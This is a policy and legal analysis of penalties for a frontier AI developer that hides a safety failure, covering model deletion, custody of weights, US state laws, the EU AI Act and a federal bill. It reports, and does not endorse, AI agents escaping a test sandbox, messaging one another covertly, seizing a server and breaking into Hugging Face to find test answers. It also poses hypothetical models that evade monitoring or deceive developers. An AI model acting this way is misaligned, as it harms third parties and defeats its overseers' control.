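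OkCupid gave user photos to Clarifai, an AI company, in 2014. Clarifai certified to the FTC in April 2026 that it had deleted the data, and said it had destroyed the face-recognition models trained on 3 million photos, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The Next Web reported in *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) that the FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Publicity and questions from Congress may have prompted the deletion, which the settlement did not require. But it came 12 years after the transfer, when any commercial advantage from the photos had probably faded.

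The FTC still orders companies to delete data. In June 2026, it told an education technology company to delete unnecessary records after a breach affecting 10.1 million students, according to Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026).

The wider change came from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed the FTC to review past orders and seek to undo any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December 2025 the agency set aside a settlement that had barred Rytr, a writing tool, from offering a service for generating customer reviews. DiResta (2026), who represented Rite Aid in its settlement, writes in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that the agency still pursues companies that deceive customers about what their AI products can do. The recent deception cases he describes ended in payments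 and bans on selling or on further false claims, and he doesn't mention any destroyed models.

A developer that lied to customers about a safety failure could therefore still face an FTC case, but probably not a deletion order under current policy. A later commission can lift a sales ban, as it did for Rytr, but it cannot restore a deleted model.

### Legal grounds when the wrong is concealment

No statute expressly authorizes the FTC to order the deletion of models. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter based the power on the agency's authority to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law". Deletion closely fit the alleged violation in the Everalbum case, because the company had built its models from the data it was accused of misusing. When a privacy group commented on the settlement, the FTC defended deletion by saying that it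 addressed the practices in the complaint.

A developer that conceals a safety failure may have trained its model lawfully. Its misconduct is the false statement, which deleting the model would not correct. Rite Aid is a better precedent than Everalbum for ordering deletion in such a case, because the FTC objected to how Rite Aid used its system as well as how it got the images. An agency would still have to connect the model to the deception.

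A court could most easily order a model deleted if the deception allowed the model to exist or to reach customers. Suppose a developer had promised to stop training if a test showed that its model could evade monitoring. A test in March shows that it can, but the developer hides the result and finishes training in June. The June model and anything later built from it are products of the concealment, but the March version is not. A court could order the developer to destroy the later models and keep the March version sealed, although the developer would argue that it could have fixed the problem and resumed training within weeks.

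An agency could also argue that the model is still dangerous and that deletion prevents future harm. This may fit US law better than a claim to the developer's profits. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in AMG Capital Management that the provision under which the FTC seeks injunctions doesn't let it recover money a company has already made. Daniel Wilf-Townsend argues that deletion is still allowed after this ruling because it governs future conduct and involves no payment, according to a review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship. The review also notes that copyright law expressly lets courts order destruction. An AI safety law could do the same, which would be a firmer basis for deletion than stretching consumer law.

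*The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) accepts that deletion can deter violations and limit continuing harm, but argues that the remedy has a serious flaw. An early version, *Ordering Model Deletion* (Wilf-Townsend, 2024), argues that deletion would often be disproportionate, for instance in the New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI. The problem is worse for larger models. If one in 10,000 training documents is unlawful and the model cost $1 billion to train, those documents account for $100,000 of the cost on a simple proportional view, but the wording of the Everalbum order would still require the developer to delete the whole model.

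The objection is different in a safety case, where the harm a model could do may justify losing a billion dollars. A court would instead ask whether a cheaper measure gives the same protection, as locking the weights away often would.

Deleting the model also destroys evidence. Investigators may need to rerun the test whose result the developer hid, and the developer may need the model for its defence. The Everalbum order exempted material that the law required the company to keep, and gave it 30 days to confirm deletion once that duty ended. After a concealed failure, someone other than the developer should hold at least one complete copy until the appeals are over.

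### What would outlast a frontier developer

The table sets out what a court or regulator could do with each part of a closed developer, assuming it had the legal power.

| What remains | What authorities could achieve | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and backups | Seize or delete the copies they find | A court-appointed manager, with the developer's engineers |
| Copies at cloud hosts and partners | Delete or seal them where the court has power over the holder | The host or partner, under a court order |
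| Openly released weights | Delay new downloads | Websites that host the files |
| Outputs others have trained on | Stop further supply | The developer; little can reach models already trained |
| Agents still running | Stop most of them, perhaps not what they set in motion | The developer, cloud hosts and customers |
| Research methods | Seal documents and delay their spread | A court, or the new owner of the trade secrets |
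| Staff | Bar named individuals; the rest move elsewhere | A regulator or court |
| Chips and data centres | Seize or transfer them | The court-appointed manager, lenders and landlords |
| Customers | Transfer them | The court-appointed manager and competitors |

#### Weights and copies

Speed matters most when securing the weights, because they can be copied quickly. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Someone could copy it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 27 minutes. If a regulator announces a closure on Friday and sends inspectors on Monday, they may find every official copy in place and still not know whether another exists.

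If the developer encrypted every backup beforehand with a key held in secure hardware, destroying the key makes all of the backups unreadable at once, including any that inspectors failed to find. Copies that someone decrypted earlier remain usable. Access logs show who could have made such copies, which is another reason to secure the logs before the developer knows that an order is coming.

Partners are harder to deal with because some have their own rights to the models, as Microsoft did to OpenAI's. A court cannot assume that such a partner must give up its copy just because the developer broke the law. The FTC's orders bind people who know of the order and act together with the company. An independent licensee would probably have to be a party to the case to be bound, and deleting a copy in a foreign data centre may require an order from that country's courts.

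A cloud provider could cut off the developer's service sooner than a judge could. But *The Law of Stop* cautions that being technically able to block access doesn't give a firm the legal right to do so. An AI law could settle this by protecting a provider that suspends service at the regulator's request and making the regulator liable if the request was unjustified.

#### Open weights, outputs and agents

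Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Hosting sites can remove the files and courts can forbid companies to use them, but this mostly affects law-abiding users. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) noted that nobody knew how the FTC would treat a company that openly released a model it had been ordered to delete. That uncertainty could tempt a developer facing deletion to publish the weights, either out of conviction or to defeat the order. The first order should therefore forbid the developer to release or transfer the model, before anyone argues about deletion.

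A closed model's capabilities can also spread, though less completely, through its outputs. Another developer can train a model on those outputs, a technique called distillation, and so pick up some of the original's skills without having its weights. That developer may have done nothing wrong. The Everalbum wording, "in whole or in part", could in theory require the deletion of every model trained on such outputs, though a court is unlikely to go that far. Some of those models' developers would have had no way of knowing which text on the internet came from the banned model.

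An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps using software tools. An agent that depends on the closed developer's servers stops when they do. Several bills would also require developers to have a working way to shut their models down. But the agent may have rented a server, scheduled a program or created an account that keeps working without it, or it may stop halfway through moving a customer's database. Customers therefore need a list of their active agents and time to cancel each one's passwords and permissions, unless the agents are the danger.

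#### Methods, people and machines

A court can seal a developer's documents, and whoever owns its trade secrets can sue a former employee who takes them. But researchers will still remember which approaches failed, and this may be the most valuable thing a new employer gets. Rebuilding also takes less compute as methods improve. At the rate of efficiency gains that Ho and colleagues estimated, a team that starts again 16 months later needs only a quarter of the original amount.

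Most of the staff will have done nothing wrong, and in California they can usually join a rival the next day. A regulator with a power like the one banking regulators use can bar the people who hid the failure. It shouldn't bar everyone who knows how to train the model, because that group includes the people best able to make the next one safe.

Chips are the easiest asset for the authorities to seize, but holding them is the least useful. They lose value quickly, lenders may have a claim on them, and many belong to cloud companies that will rent them to someone else. Unless the authorities keep the chips idle, closing the developer does not reduce the world's computing power.

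### Four months, on average

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that openly released models trail the best closed ones by about four months. On this estimate, if a regulator deleted a closed model on the day of its release and no closed rival could match it, the public would have a comparable open model about four months later. If the model had already been on sale for three months, a comparable open model would arrive about one month after the deletion.

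Courts could rarely delete a model before an open one caught up with it, because few legal proceedings are that quick. California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the accident, but the first fine came more than eight months after it, about twice the average time open models take to catch up. Appeals would add years. Deletion would also not make customers safer if a closed competitor already sold an equally capable model.

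Open models can have a short average delay in catching up with the leader but a long delay in the abilities that matter most. Suppose they take two months to match the leader on eight abilities and 12 months on the other two. The average is four months, but if those two abilities are breaking into computer networks and designing pathogens, deletion delays them by a year. The dangerous abilities could also be the first to spread. A regulator should test open models for the particular ability it is worried about and ignore the average.

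The figure also counts from a model's release, but a concealed failure may involve a model that the developer has used only internally. If the developer finished that model six months before its planned release, deleting it immediately could gain ten months. The lag itself might also grow by an unknown amount after a closure, because open developers who train on a closed model's answers would lose one of their sources.

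Models with comparable scores can behave differently. If the hidden failure was that a model deceived its testers, an open model with the same skills might not deceive them. Deleting the original model could then remove that danger permanently, even though other models matched its capability within months. The open model could also be more dangerous in another way, because anyone who runs it can remove its safeguards and nobody monitors how they use it.

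### Losing the people who watch the model

Because of these limits, some people argue that closure would make matters worse. A developer employs people who look for misuse, investigate strange behaviour and repair broken safeguards. Closure would disperse them, while copies of the model would remain with partners, thieves or anyone who had downloaded it. Customers would move to other models, perhaps with weaker monitoring, and the engineers who understood the failure would take jobs where nobody asked them about it.

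This argument is serious when the developer's safety staff did their work and its executives hid what they found. It is much weaker when the monitoring was part of the deception. If the developer deleted its logs, for example, its monitoring team was not protecting the public. The argument also assumes that the staff would stay if the company survived, but a scandal may drive out the most conscientious employees first.

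Supporters of closure reply that it stops a reckless operator from training its next model, even if the existing weights have already leaked. Former staff may build something similar elsewhere, but more slowly and under managers who know what happened to the last company. Closure would also warn other developers that they could lose their company for hiding a failure. That might deter executives who regard fines as a business expense, though less so if they saw the founders raise money for a new company within the year.

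Whether closure is the better choice depends on the source of the danger. If the danger is that people at the company kept running an unsafe system and lying about it, closure removes much of the risk. If the danger is the model's abilities and copies already exist outside the company, closure achieves little beyond delay, and the authorities would probably do better to replace the managers and keep the monitoring team at work.

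### Who should hold the weights

Deleting a closed developer's models best protects the copies authorities control from later theft and misuse. But deletion is irreversible, so a developer that wins its appeal, as Andersen did, cannot get its models back. Authorities should therefore delete a model only after investigators have finished with it and a court has confirmed the finding against the developer.

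While the case continues, a court can place the model in custody instead of ordering its deletion. It can appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes control of a company's property and manages it under the court's direction. The receiver could move one encrypted copy to a machine with no network connection and divide the key among, for example, the court, the regulator and an independent laboratory, so that at least two of them must agree before anyone can run the model. This would preserve the evidence and keep the model's return possible. But the copy would be an attractive target for thieves and foreign governments, and most receivers are not experts in protecting model weights. The court would therefore also have to appoint technical staff, and probably keep some of the developer's own.

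Bankruptcy makes deletion harder, because an administrator must raise money for creditors and the weights may be worth more than all the company's other assets combined. The Rite Aid case offers some reassurance. The company had filed for bankruptcy in October 2023, which normally halts claims against a company, but the FTC's action fell under an exception for a regulator's policing powers. The order did not affect how assets were distributed to creditors. A safety regulator would need to go further and block the sale of the weights, preferably before bidding starts, and creditors would object strongly.

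A sale to a rival preserves the service and the jobs, and raises money for victims and creditors. It makes sense if the original managers were the problem and the buyer has better controls. But the buyer also gets a model with a known safety failure, and has a reason to play that failure down because it has just paid for the model. The sale may also leave even fewer frontier developers, which would make the next threat of closure less believable. A regulator could let the rival take the customers, data centres and staff while keeping the weights in custody until outsiders have tested them, though this would lower the sale price, perhaps by a lot.

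A government could take over the developer. It could keep the safety staff together, hold the weights securely and continue essential services without seeking a quick profit. But it would also acquire a powerful model whose users might include its own armed forces and intelligence agencies, which regulators find hard to restrain. Foreign customers would have reason to leave. The owners would claim compensation, so unless the law reduced the payment, a takeover might reward the shareholders of a company that had deceived the public. A takeover with a fixed end date, limited to securing the weights and moving customers elsewhere, would avoid some of these problems.

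A supervised wind-down looks best in most cases. The company would continue to exist for a limited period under a monitor or receiver, but could not train or release anything. It would freeze all transfers of weights on the first day and shut down the system that failed. Customers of its other models might get 90 days to move, with longer for hospitals and similar users. The safety team would stay until the last model went offline, then help the receiver seal one copy and delete the others. If the failure affected every model, keeping them running for 90 days would be too dangerous, and customers would have to use whatever alternatives were available.

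### Writing the plan before it is needed

A wind-down like this would probably fail if the authorities had to plan it during the crisis. Large US banks have to write plans for their own failure, such as the one Wells Fargo had to redo in 2016. Banks are easier to close than AI developers, since a regulator can move deposits to another bank overnight without worrying that the old one has kept a copy.

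An AI developer's plan would need to list every place where it stores weights, everyone who can decrypt them, and each partner with a right to a copy. The plan should also name the customers that could not cope with a sudden loss of service and the models they could use instead. The regulator could test the plan once a year by choosing a minor model and asking the developer to withdraw it, seal one copy and delete the rest while an inspector watched. A developer that missed some copies in this test would probably also miss some copies of its best model.

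The plan also needs funding, because Takata and Andersen had little money left for the people who depended on them when they failed. Keeping 100 safety and security staff for six months at $1 million a year each would cost $50 million. A frontier developer could easily afford that in a good year but might be unable to raise it in its last month. US nuclear operators have to set aside money for dismantling their plants while the plants are still earning it. A frontier developer could similarly fund its plan in advance, using an account that neither its managers nor its creditors can touch.

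## Penalties that frontier AI laws allow today

If an authority proved in December 2026 that a frontier developer had lied about a safety failure, the laws written for such companies would allow California to seek up to $1 million per violation and the European Commission to fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. New York and Illinois have passed laws much like California's, but they don't take effect until 1 January 2027. None of the four laws provides for removing executives, appointing an independent monitor or closing the company. Only the European law provides for taking a model off the market.

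### Four laws side by side

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York and Illinois used much of the same wording in their own laws. All three states' laws cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put most duties on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU AI Act applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU and adds duties for the most capable models.

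The table compares the EU act with the state laws as they appear in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | Fines since August 2026 |
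| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | "Without undue delay" |
| False statements | Banned if about catastrophic risk or the developer's own safety framework | Same as California | Same as California | Fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information |
| Maximum penalty | $1M per violation | $1M for the first violation, $3M for each later one | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15M, whichever is higher |
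| Who enforces | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| Whistleblower protection | Special rules for safety staff; general law for others | General law only | Special rules for safety staff; all employees who report violations | EU whistleblower directive |
| Power over a model | None | None | None | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |

### Failures that a developer may keep to itself

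A developer has to report only a "critical safety incident", which the three states define almost identically. The term covers theft of model weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model, if it leads to death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The term also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless the deception happens during a test designed to provoke it.

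These definitions leave out many serious failures. If a model escapes its test environment and breaks into a customer's servers, causing $20 million in repair costs but no injuries, the damage is far below $1 billion. The developer probably has to report the break-in only if the model also deceived it in the way described above. Lawmakers narrowed some categories of SB 53 to incidents that cause harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Under these laws, developers can usually keep near misses private, even though these are often the best warning a regulator can get.

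The deadlines differ in length and in when they start. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. Illinois's 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, which makes it harder to gain time by delaying an official conclusion. New York's law refers to a formal determination "or" a reasonable belief, so a developer might argue for the later date.

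The laws are weaker on corrections. In all three states, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one, but has no explicit duty to do so. Cruise told the federal road-safety agency in its second report that there were no updates, although its staff knew that the first had left out the dragging. A developer that did this with an AI incident could still violate the ban on false statements, but an explicit duty to correct reports would be easier to enforce.

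### What counts as a lie

The bans on false statements are broader than the duty to report. They cover materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whether made to a regulator, a customer or a journalist. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety framework, the document in which they must explain how they test their models for dangerous abilities and what they do about any they find.

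A statement is exempt only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. An honest but careless falsehood can therefore be a violation. This eases the problem Coffee described, because the state doesn't have to prove what executives were thinking. It still has to prove that the statement was false, which requires the test results.

When large developers release a model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state, normally every three months. A developer that hid a dangerous test result would probably have to leave it out of one of these documents. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must explain why and keep the full version for five years, so investigators could later compare the two versions.

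Every frontier developer must report incidents and avoid false statements, but the main penalty clauses in all three states apply only to large developers. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue could train a frontier model, lie about it and owe nothing under these clauses.

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A developer working for the military could try to rely on this exception, although a contract that only requires secrecy may not conflict with a confidential report to the state.

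### Seven and a half minutes of revenue

Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. The figure is unaudited and projects current sales over a whole year. At that rate, the company takes in about $133,000 a minute, so California's maximum penalty for one violation equals about seven and a half minutes of revenue.

In the earlier example, a company gained $300 million by hiding a safety failure. Even if California were certain to catch it and imposed the maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, the company would still be $299 million better off. Better detection therefore can't make the fine outweigh the gain.

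The total depends on how a court counts violations, and the penalty clause in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* gives no rule for counting them. One cover-up could break several rules. The developer might fail to report the incident, send the state a false summary, publish a false transparency report, lie about following its framework and also fail to follow it. Those five violations would cost up to $5 million in California. Once the other laws are in force, New York and Illinois could each add $13 million, if their courts applied the $3 million limit to the last four violations. The total of $31 million is less than four hours of revenue. A court might instead apply the higher limit only to a developer that had already been penalised.

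None of the main state penalties grows with each day that a developer conceals a safety failure. New York and Illinois do charge by the day when a large developer fails to file a statement listing its owners, addresses and contacts. The developer must file before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. The penalty for operating without this statement is only $1,000 a day, although the requirement resembles a licence. A full year would cost $365,000, which is less than three minutes of revenue at OpenAI's reported rate.

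California considered larger penalties. Amendments cut the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly's analysis. SB 1047 had tied penalties to the cost of the computing power used to train a model, with up to 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million. Such penalties rise with the cost of training, whereas a fixed $10 million would still have been only 75 minutes of revenue.

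Even with such low limits on fines, a developer caught lying could plausibly lose more in other ways, because the lie would alarm cautious customers and might lead investors to sue. But these losses depend on publicity, and SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests. Publicity would therefore depend largely on whether the attorney general brought a case in open court. With fines this small, developers would probably settle quickly, perhaps without admitting anything.

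### Three per cent of which year?

The European Commission can impose much larger fines. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* caps them at 3% of worldwide turnover "in the preceding financial year" or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million.

For a decision in December 2026, the limit is normally 3% of turnover in 2025, which matters a lot for a company that is growing quickly. Suppose a developer had turnover of $15 billion in 2025 (an assumed figure) and sales running at $70 billion a year by the time the Commission decided. The limit would be $450 million, compared with $2.1 billion if it were based on the current sales rate. To deter a company that gains $300 million by staying silent and would pay nothing for reporting, the chance of detection would have to be above 67% with the lower fine, but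 only above about 14% with the higher one.

The Commission could raise the limit by waiting until January, when 2026 would become the preceding year. A fast-growing developer therefore has a reason to settle before its financial year ends. A law could remove this effect by basing the limit on turnover in the year of the violation or the year before the decision, whichever is higher.

The EU also requires less proof. The Commission can fine a provider that acted "intentionally or negligently", including for giving it incomplete or misleading information. A half-truth in answer to the Commission's questions would be enough, even if nobody could show who decided to leave out the rest. But the same clause covers careless mistakes and deliberate lies, so the Commission has to distinguish between them when it sets the fine. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* reproduces the act's statement that the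 EU's Court of Justice can review these decisions with unlimited jurisdiction over penalties, so the Court may change a fine as well as cancel it.

Before it fines a provider, the Commission can also demand documents and information under Article 91, evaluate a model under Article 92, and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model under Article 93. A provider that refuses any of these can be fined up to the same 3%.

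Withdrawal is the nearest equivalent in these laws to grounding the 737 MAX. It is meant to bring a provider into compliance or deal with a serious risk, so it would be a poor fit for a developer that had lied about a failure it had since repaired. It also depends on the provider obeying. If selling a model in Europe earned more than the fine, a developer could be tempted to pay and keep selling, although the Commission might fine it again. A model withdrawn from the European market could also still run inside the company or be sold elsewhere.

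### Employees who speak up

Because the fines are small, the laws may do more good by raising the chance of detection. SB 53 bars developers from punishing safety staff who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. An employee who sues must show that speaking up more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The developer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. While the case is pending, a court can order the developer to stop retaliating, and an appeal does not suspend the order.

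The special whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who runs the storage systems and sees someone deleting test logs has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill, although outside testers may be the first to see a dangerous result. Illinois goes further by amending its general whistleblower law to protect any employee who in good faith discloses a violation of its AI act. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

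Large developers in California and Illinois must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and quarterly updates to directors and officers, except anyone accused in the report. Executives who receive these updates will find it harder to claim later that they weren't informed.

Japan's regulator gave TEPCO the name of the man who had reported its hidden cracks. SB 53 only partly protects employees from being identified in this way. The attorney general can pass an employee's report to other parts of government, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. That list does not include the risk of identifying the employee, although the attorney general must protect the employee's identity in the published annual summary.

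Illinois will add another source of information in 2028 by requiring each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), California and New York have no equivalent requirement. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the developer's internal controls. The developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the result, but it chooses the auditor and can restrict note-taking and copying.

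### Sanctions the laws leave out

The state laws lack the intermediate sanctions in the pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed. The attorney general can ask a court for a modest fine, but the acts don't provide for suspending a model, limiting training or sending in a monitor if the developer lies again. SB 53 allows court orders against a developer's conduct only to protect whistleblowers, so a judge would need some other law to stop a dangerous model.

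Other laws may fill part of this gap, because SB 53 adds to a developer's existing duties. California's general law against unfair business practices lets courts issue injunctions and even appoint a receiver. It is uncertain whether a court would use this law to halt a frontier model, and the developer would argue that the legislature had chosen a $1 million fine as the remedy. Securities law lets a court bar executives who deceive investors, and federal prosecutors used general fraud law against Boeing and Takata. Settlements in such cases can include a monitor, as Takata's did.

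False reports to a state agency are also harder to prosecute under federal law. Federal prosecutors were able to charge Cruise with filing a false record because its report went to a federal agency. A false report to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, would not normally be the same federal offence. Prosecutors could charge fraud instead, but they would have to prove a scheme to obtain money or property.

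A developer facing only these AI laws would keep its weights, managers and methods. Even the EU's power to withdraw a model does not explicitly extend to destroying the weights. If the developer sold the weights, the state acts would require the buyer to update some paperwork but would not let the state block the sale.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 came in February 2026, a few weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had treated as posing a high cybersecurity risk. The group said OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or escaping control, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying the framework required those safeguards only if a model could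 also work on its own for long periods.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking a promise, not of concealment, since the two sides disagreed mainly about what a published document meant. If the Midas Project was right, OpenAI failed to comply with its own framework, and the maximum penalty under SB 53 would be $1 million per violation. But only the attorney general can sue, so the group could not take the question to court. The law also doesn't require the attorney general to answer such a complaint or explain a decision not to pursue it.

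The dispute shows a weakness in penalising developers for breaking their own frameworks. The developer writes the framework and can word it loosely. It can also change it later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A higher penalty would give developers more reason both to keep their promises and to promise less. The EU partly avoids this problem by writing its main duties into the act, although companies still have considerable freedom in how they meet them.

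### A federal bill with emergency powers

The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill drafted for Representative Jay Obernolte and dated 22 July 2026, would add many of the missing powers. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. These would include any theft of model weights and any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt, so developers would have to report many near misses.

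The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. A developer that hid an incident for 180 days could therefore be fined $180 million, compared with $1 million for one violation in California. This is a large improvement, but it is still too small for the earlier example, in which the chance of detection was 20% and reporting carried no penalty. The fine for hiding the failure had to exceed $1.5 billion in that case. At $1 million a day, it would take more than four years to reach that amount.

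Daily fines also make it harder for a developer to admit a failure it has already hidden. After 100 days of silence, it may already owe $100 million, which it can avoid paying only by continuing to hide the failure. The bill sets maximum penalties, so a court could impose a smaller fine, but the bill doesn't guarantee a reduction for self-reporting.

The bill's rules against lying are narrower than the states' because they apply only to particular documents. A developer could not knowingly make false statements in the report it publishes with a new model. Large developers could also be fined for false information in the statement that lists their owners and contacts, and the largest for misrepresentations or omissions in their formal response to an outside safety assessment. California's ban covers even careless false statements about catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them.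 The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own rules on AI risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Lying to a federal agency would still be a crime, but a developer that misled customers or journalists might face no penalty under the bill.

#### Suspending a model

The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order could last up to 45 days and would normally follow a warning and a chance to fix the problem, though the secretary could skip these in an emergency. The developer could request a hearing within 10 days and would get a decision within 30 days of asking. After that, the secretary could issue a 90-day order and renew it, but only after finding each time that the danger still existed.

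This procedure meets one of the objections to California's sudden suspension of Cruise by giving the developer a prompt hearing at which the government must produce its evidence. However, the hearing officer would answer to the secretary, and courts could review the first order only on constitutional grounds until a longer one replaced it. A developer could lose up to 45 days of sales to a mistaken order before a judge reviewed it.

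Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day. Over a year, that is about 5% of revenue for a company with $70 billion in annual revenue, and the company might be willing to pay it to keep its best model on sale. The criminal penalty would be a stronger deterrent. Anyone who wilfully broke an order, or directed someone else to break it, could go to prison for up to 10 years.

The orders would bind companies that took over the developer, and anyone who knew of the order and helped to get around it. They would normally cover modified versions of the model, and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. A developer could not escape by selling the weights to a new company or retraining the model slightly. But the orders would not bind an independent rival that had already trained on the outputs, and former staff could build a similar model at another company unless they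 were acting together with their old employer. The bill also gives no express power to seize or delete the weights.

An emergency order would also do little to punish concealment. The secretary would have to lift it once the danger had passed, even if the managers who had lied about it were still in charge. The bill would make these orders the federal government's only way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised bans, but it would leave no intermediate step, such as a cap on training, for a company whose models seem safe today but whose reports nobody can trust.

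#### Permanent inspectors

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess their safety practices continuously. Its inspectors would have access to staff, systems and documents, and would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours.

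The arrangement resembles an independent monitor, except that the developer would not have to do anything wrong first. Monitors usually arrive after a scandal, when the company has had time to destroy evidence. Permanent inspectors could notice a missing test result while the people who ran the test still worked at the company. Their independence would be the weak point, because each developer would choose and pay its own inspectors. The Commerce Department could revoke an inspector's licence for poor work and order an extra assessment after an incident.

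### Australia's plan and the White House accord

Australia's planned reforms include a regulator, a failure-to-prevent offence and protection for developers that report in time. Australia already has such an offence for foreign bribery. A company is guilty if an associate pays a bribe for its benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this, and prosecutors don't have to show that a director knew. A similar rule for AI would help prosecutors when an engineer knew of a failure but the chief executive did not. It would also give managers a reason to ask about bad test results, since ignorance alone would be no defence. The protection for developers that report in time would work like self-reporting credit.

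In the United States, the White House chose a voluntary agreement, which six technology companies signed in September 2026. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press, but has no legal force, so it adds no fine and no power to suspend a model. The agreement could still matter if a company publicly claimed to be keeping its promises while secretly breaking them, because regulators can sometimes treat such a false claim as deception of customers or investors. The case would depend on existing consumer or securities law, and on whether anyone outside the company could discover the breach.

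## OpenAI in 2026: agent incidents, late notice and state lawsuits

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In September, OpenAI told Australia that one of its agents had got into a government health-statistics portal in June. California sued the company in November over these and other incidents, and the European Commission was reportedly planning formal proceedings. OpenAI's staff missed warnings before the attack on Hugging Face and took four weeks to tell Australia what they had found. By early December, no court or regulator had found that OpenAI concealed a safety failure, and it was still disputed whether anyone had hidden anything on purpose.

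### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it says it never meant to release. It had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated test environment to keep their agents off the open internet. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, agents got out through a server that supplied them with software. They then used login credentials that people had left exposed online and took over parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, trying to find the answers to the test.

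Hugging Face stopped the attack and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its own network. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, asked Hugging Face about them, and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

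Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, counts the ten days from the start of the attack. OpenAI says that nearly all of that time passed before it knew its models were responsible, and that it told Hugging Face on the day it found out. If so, the delay came from OpenAI's failure to detect its models' role sooner rather than from late reporting.

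Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had signs that its test environment was failing. On 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another on the server and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, on-call staff traced a monitoring alert to a hacking test but let it continue. On 5 July, after the server crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, fixed several weaknesses and let the hacking tests resume on 7 July. Agents found another way out the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

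Staff therefore knew by 5 July that a safeguard had broken, but did not know that agents would attack another company. OpenAI reported the flaw to the maker of the server software on 6 July, but the public learned of the missed alerts only in August. California's SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report such a near miss.

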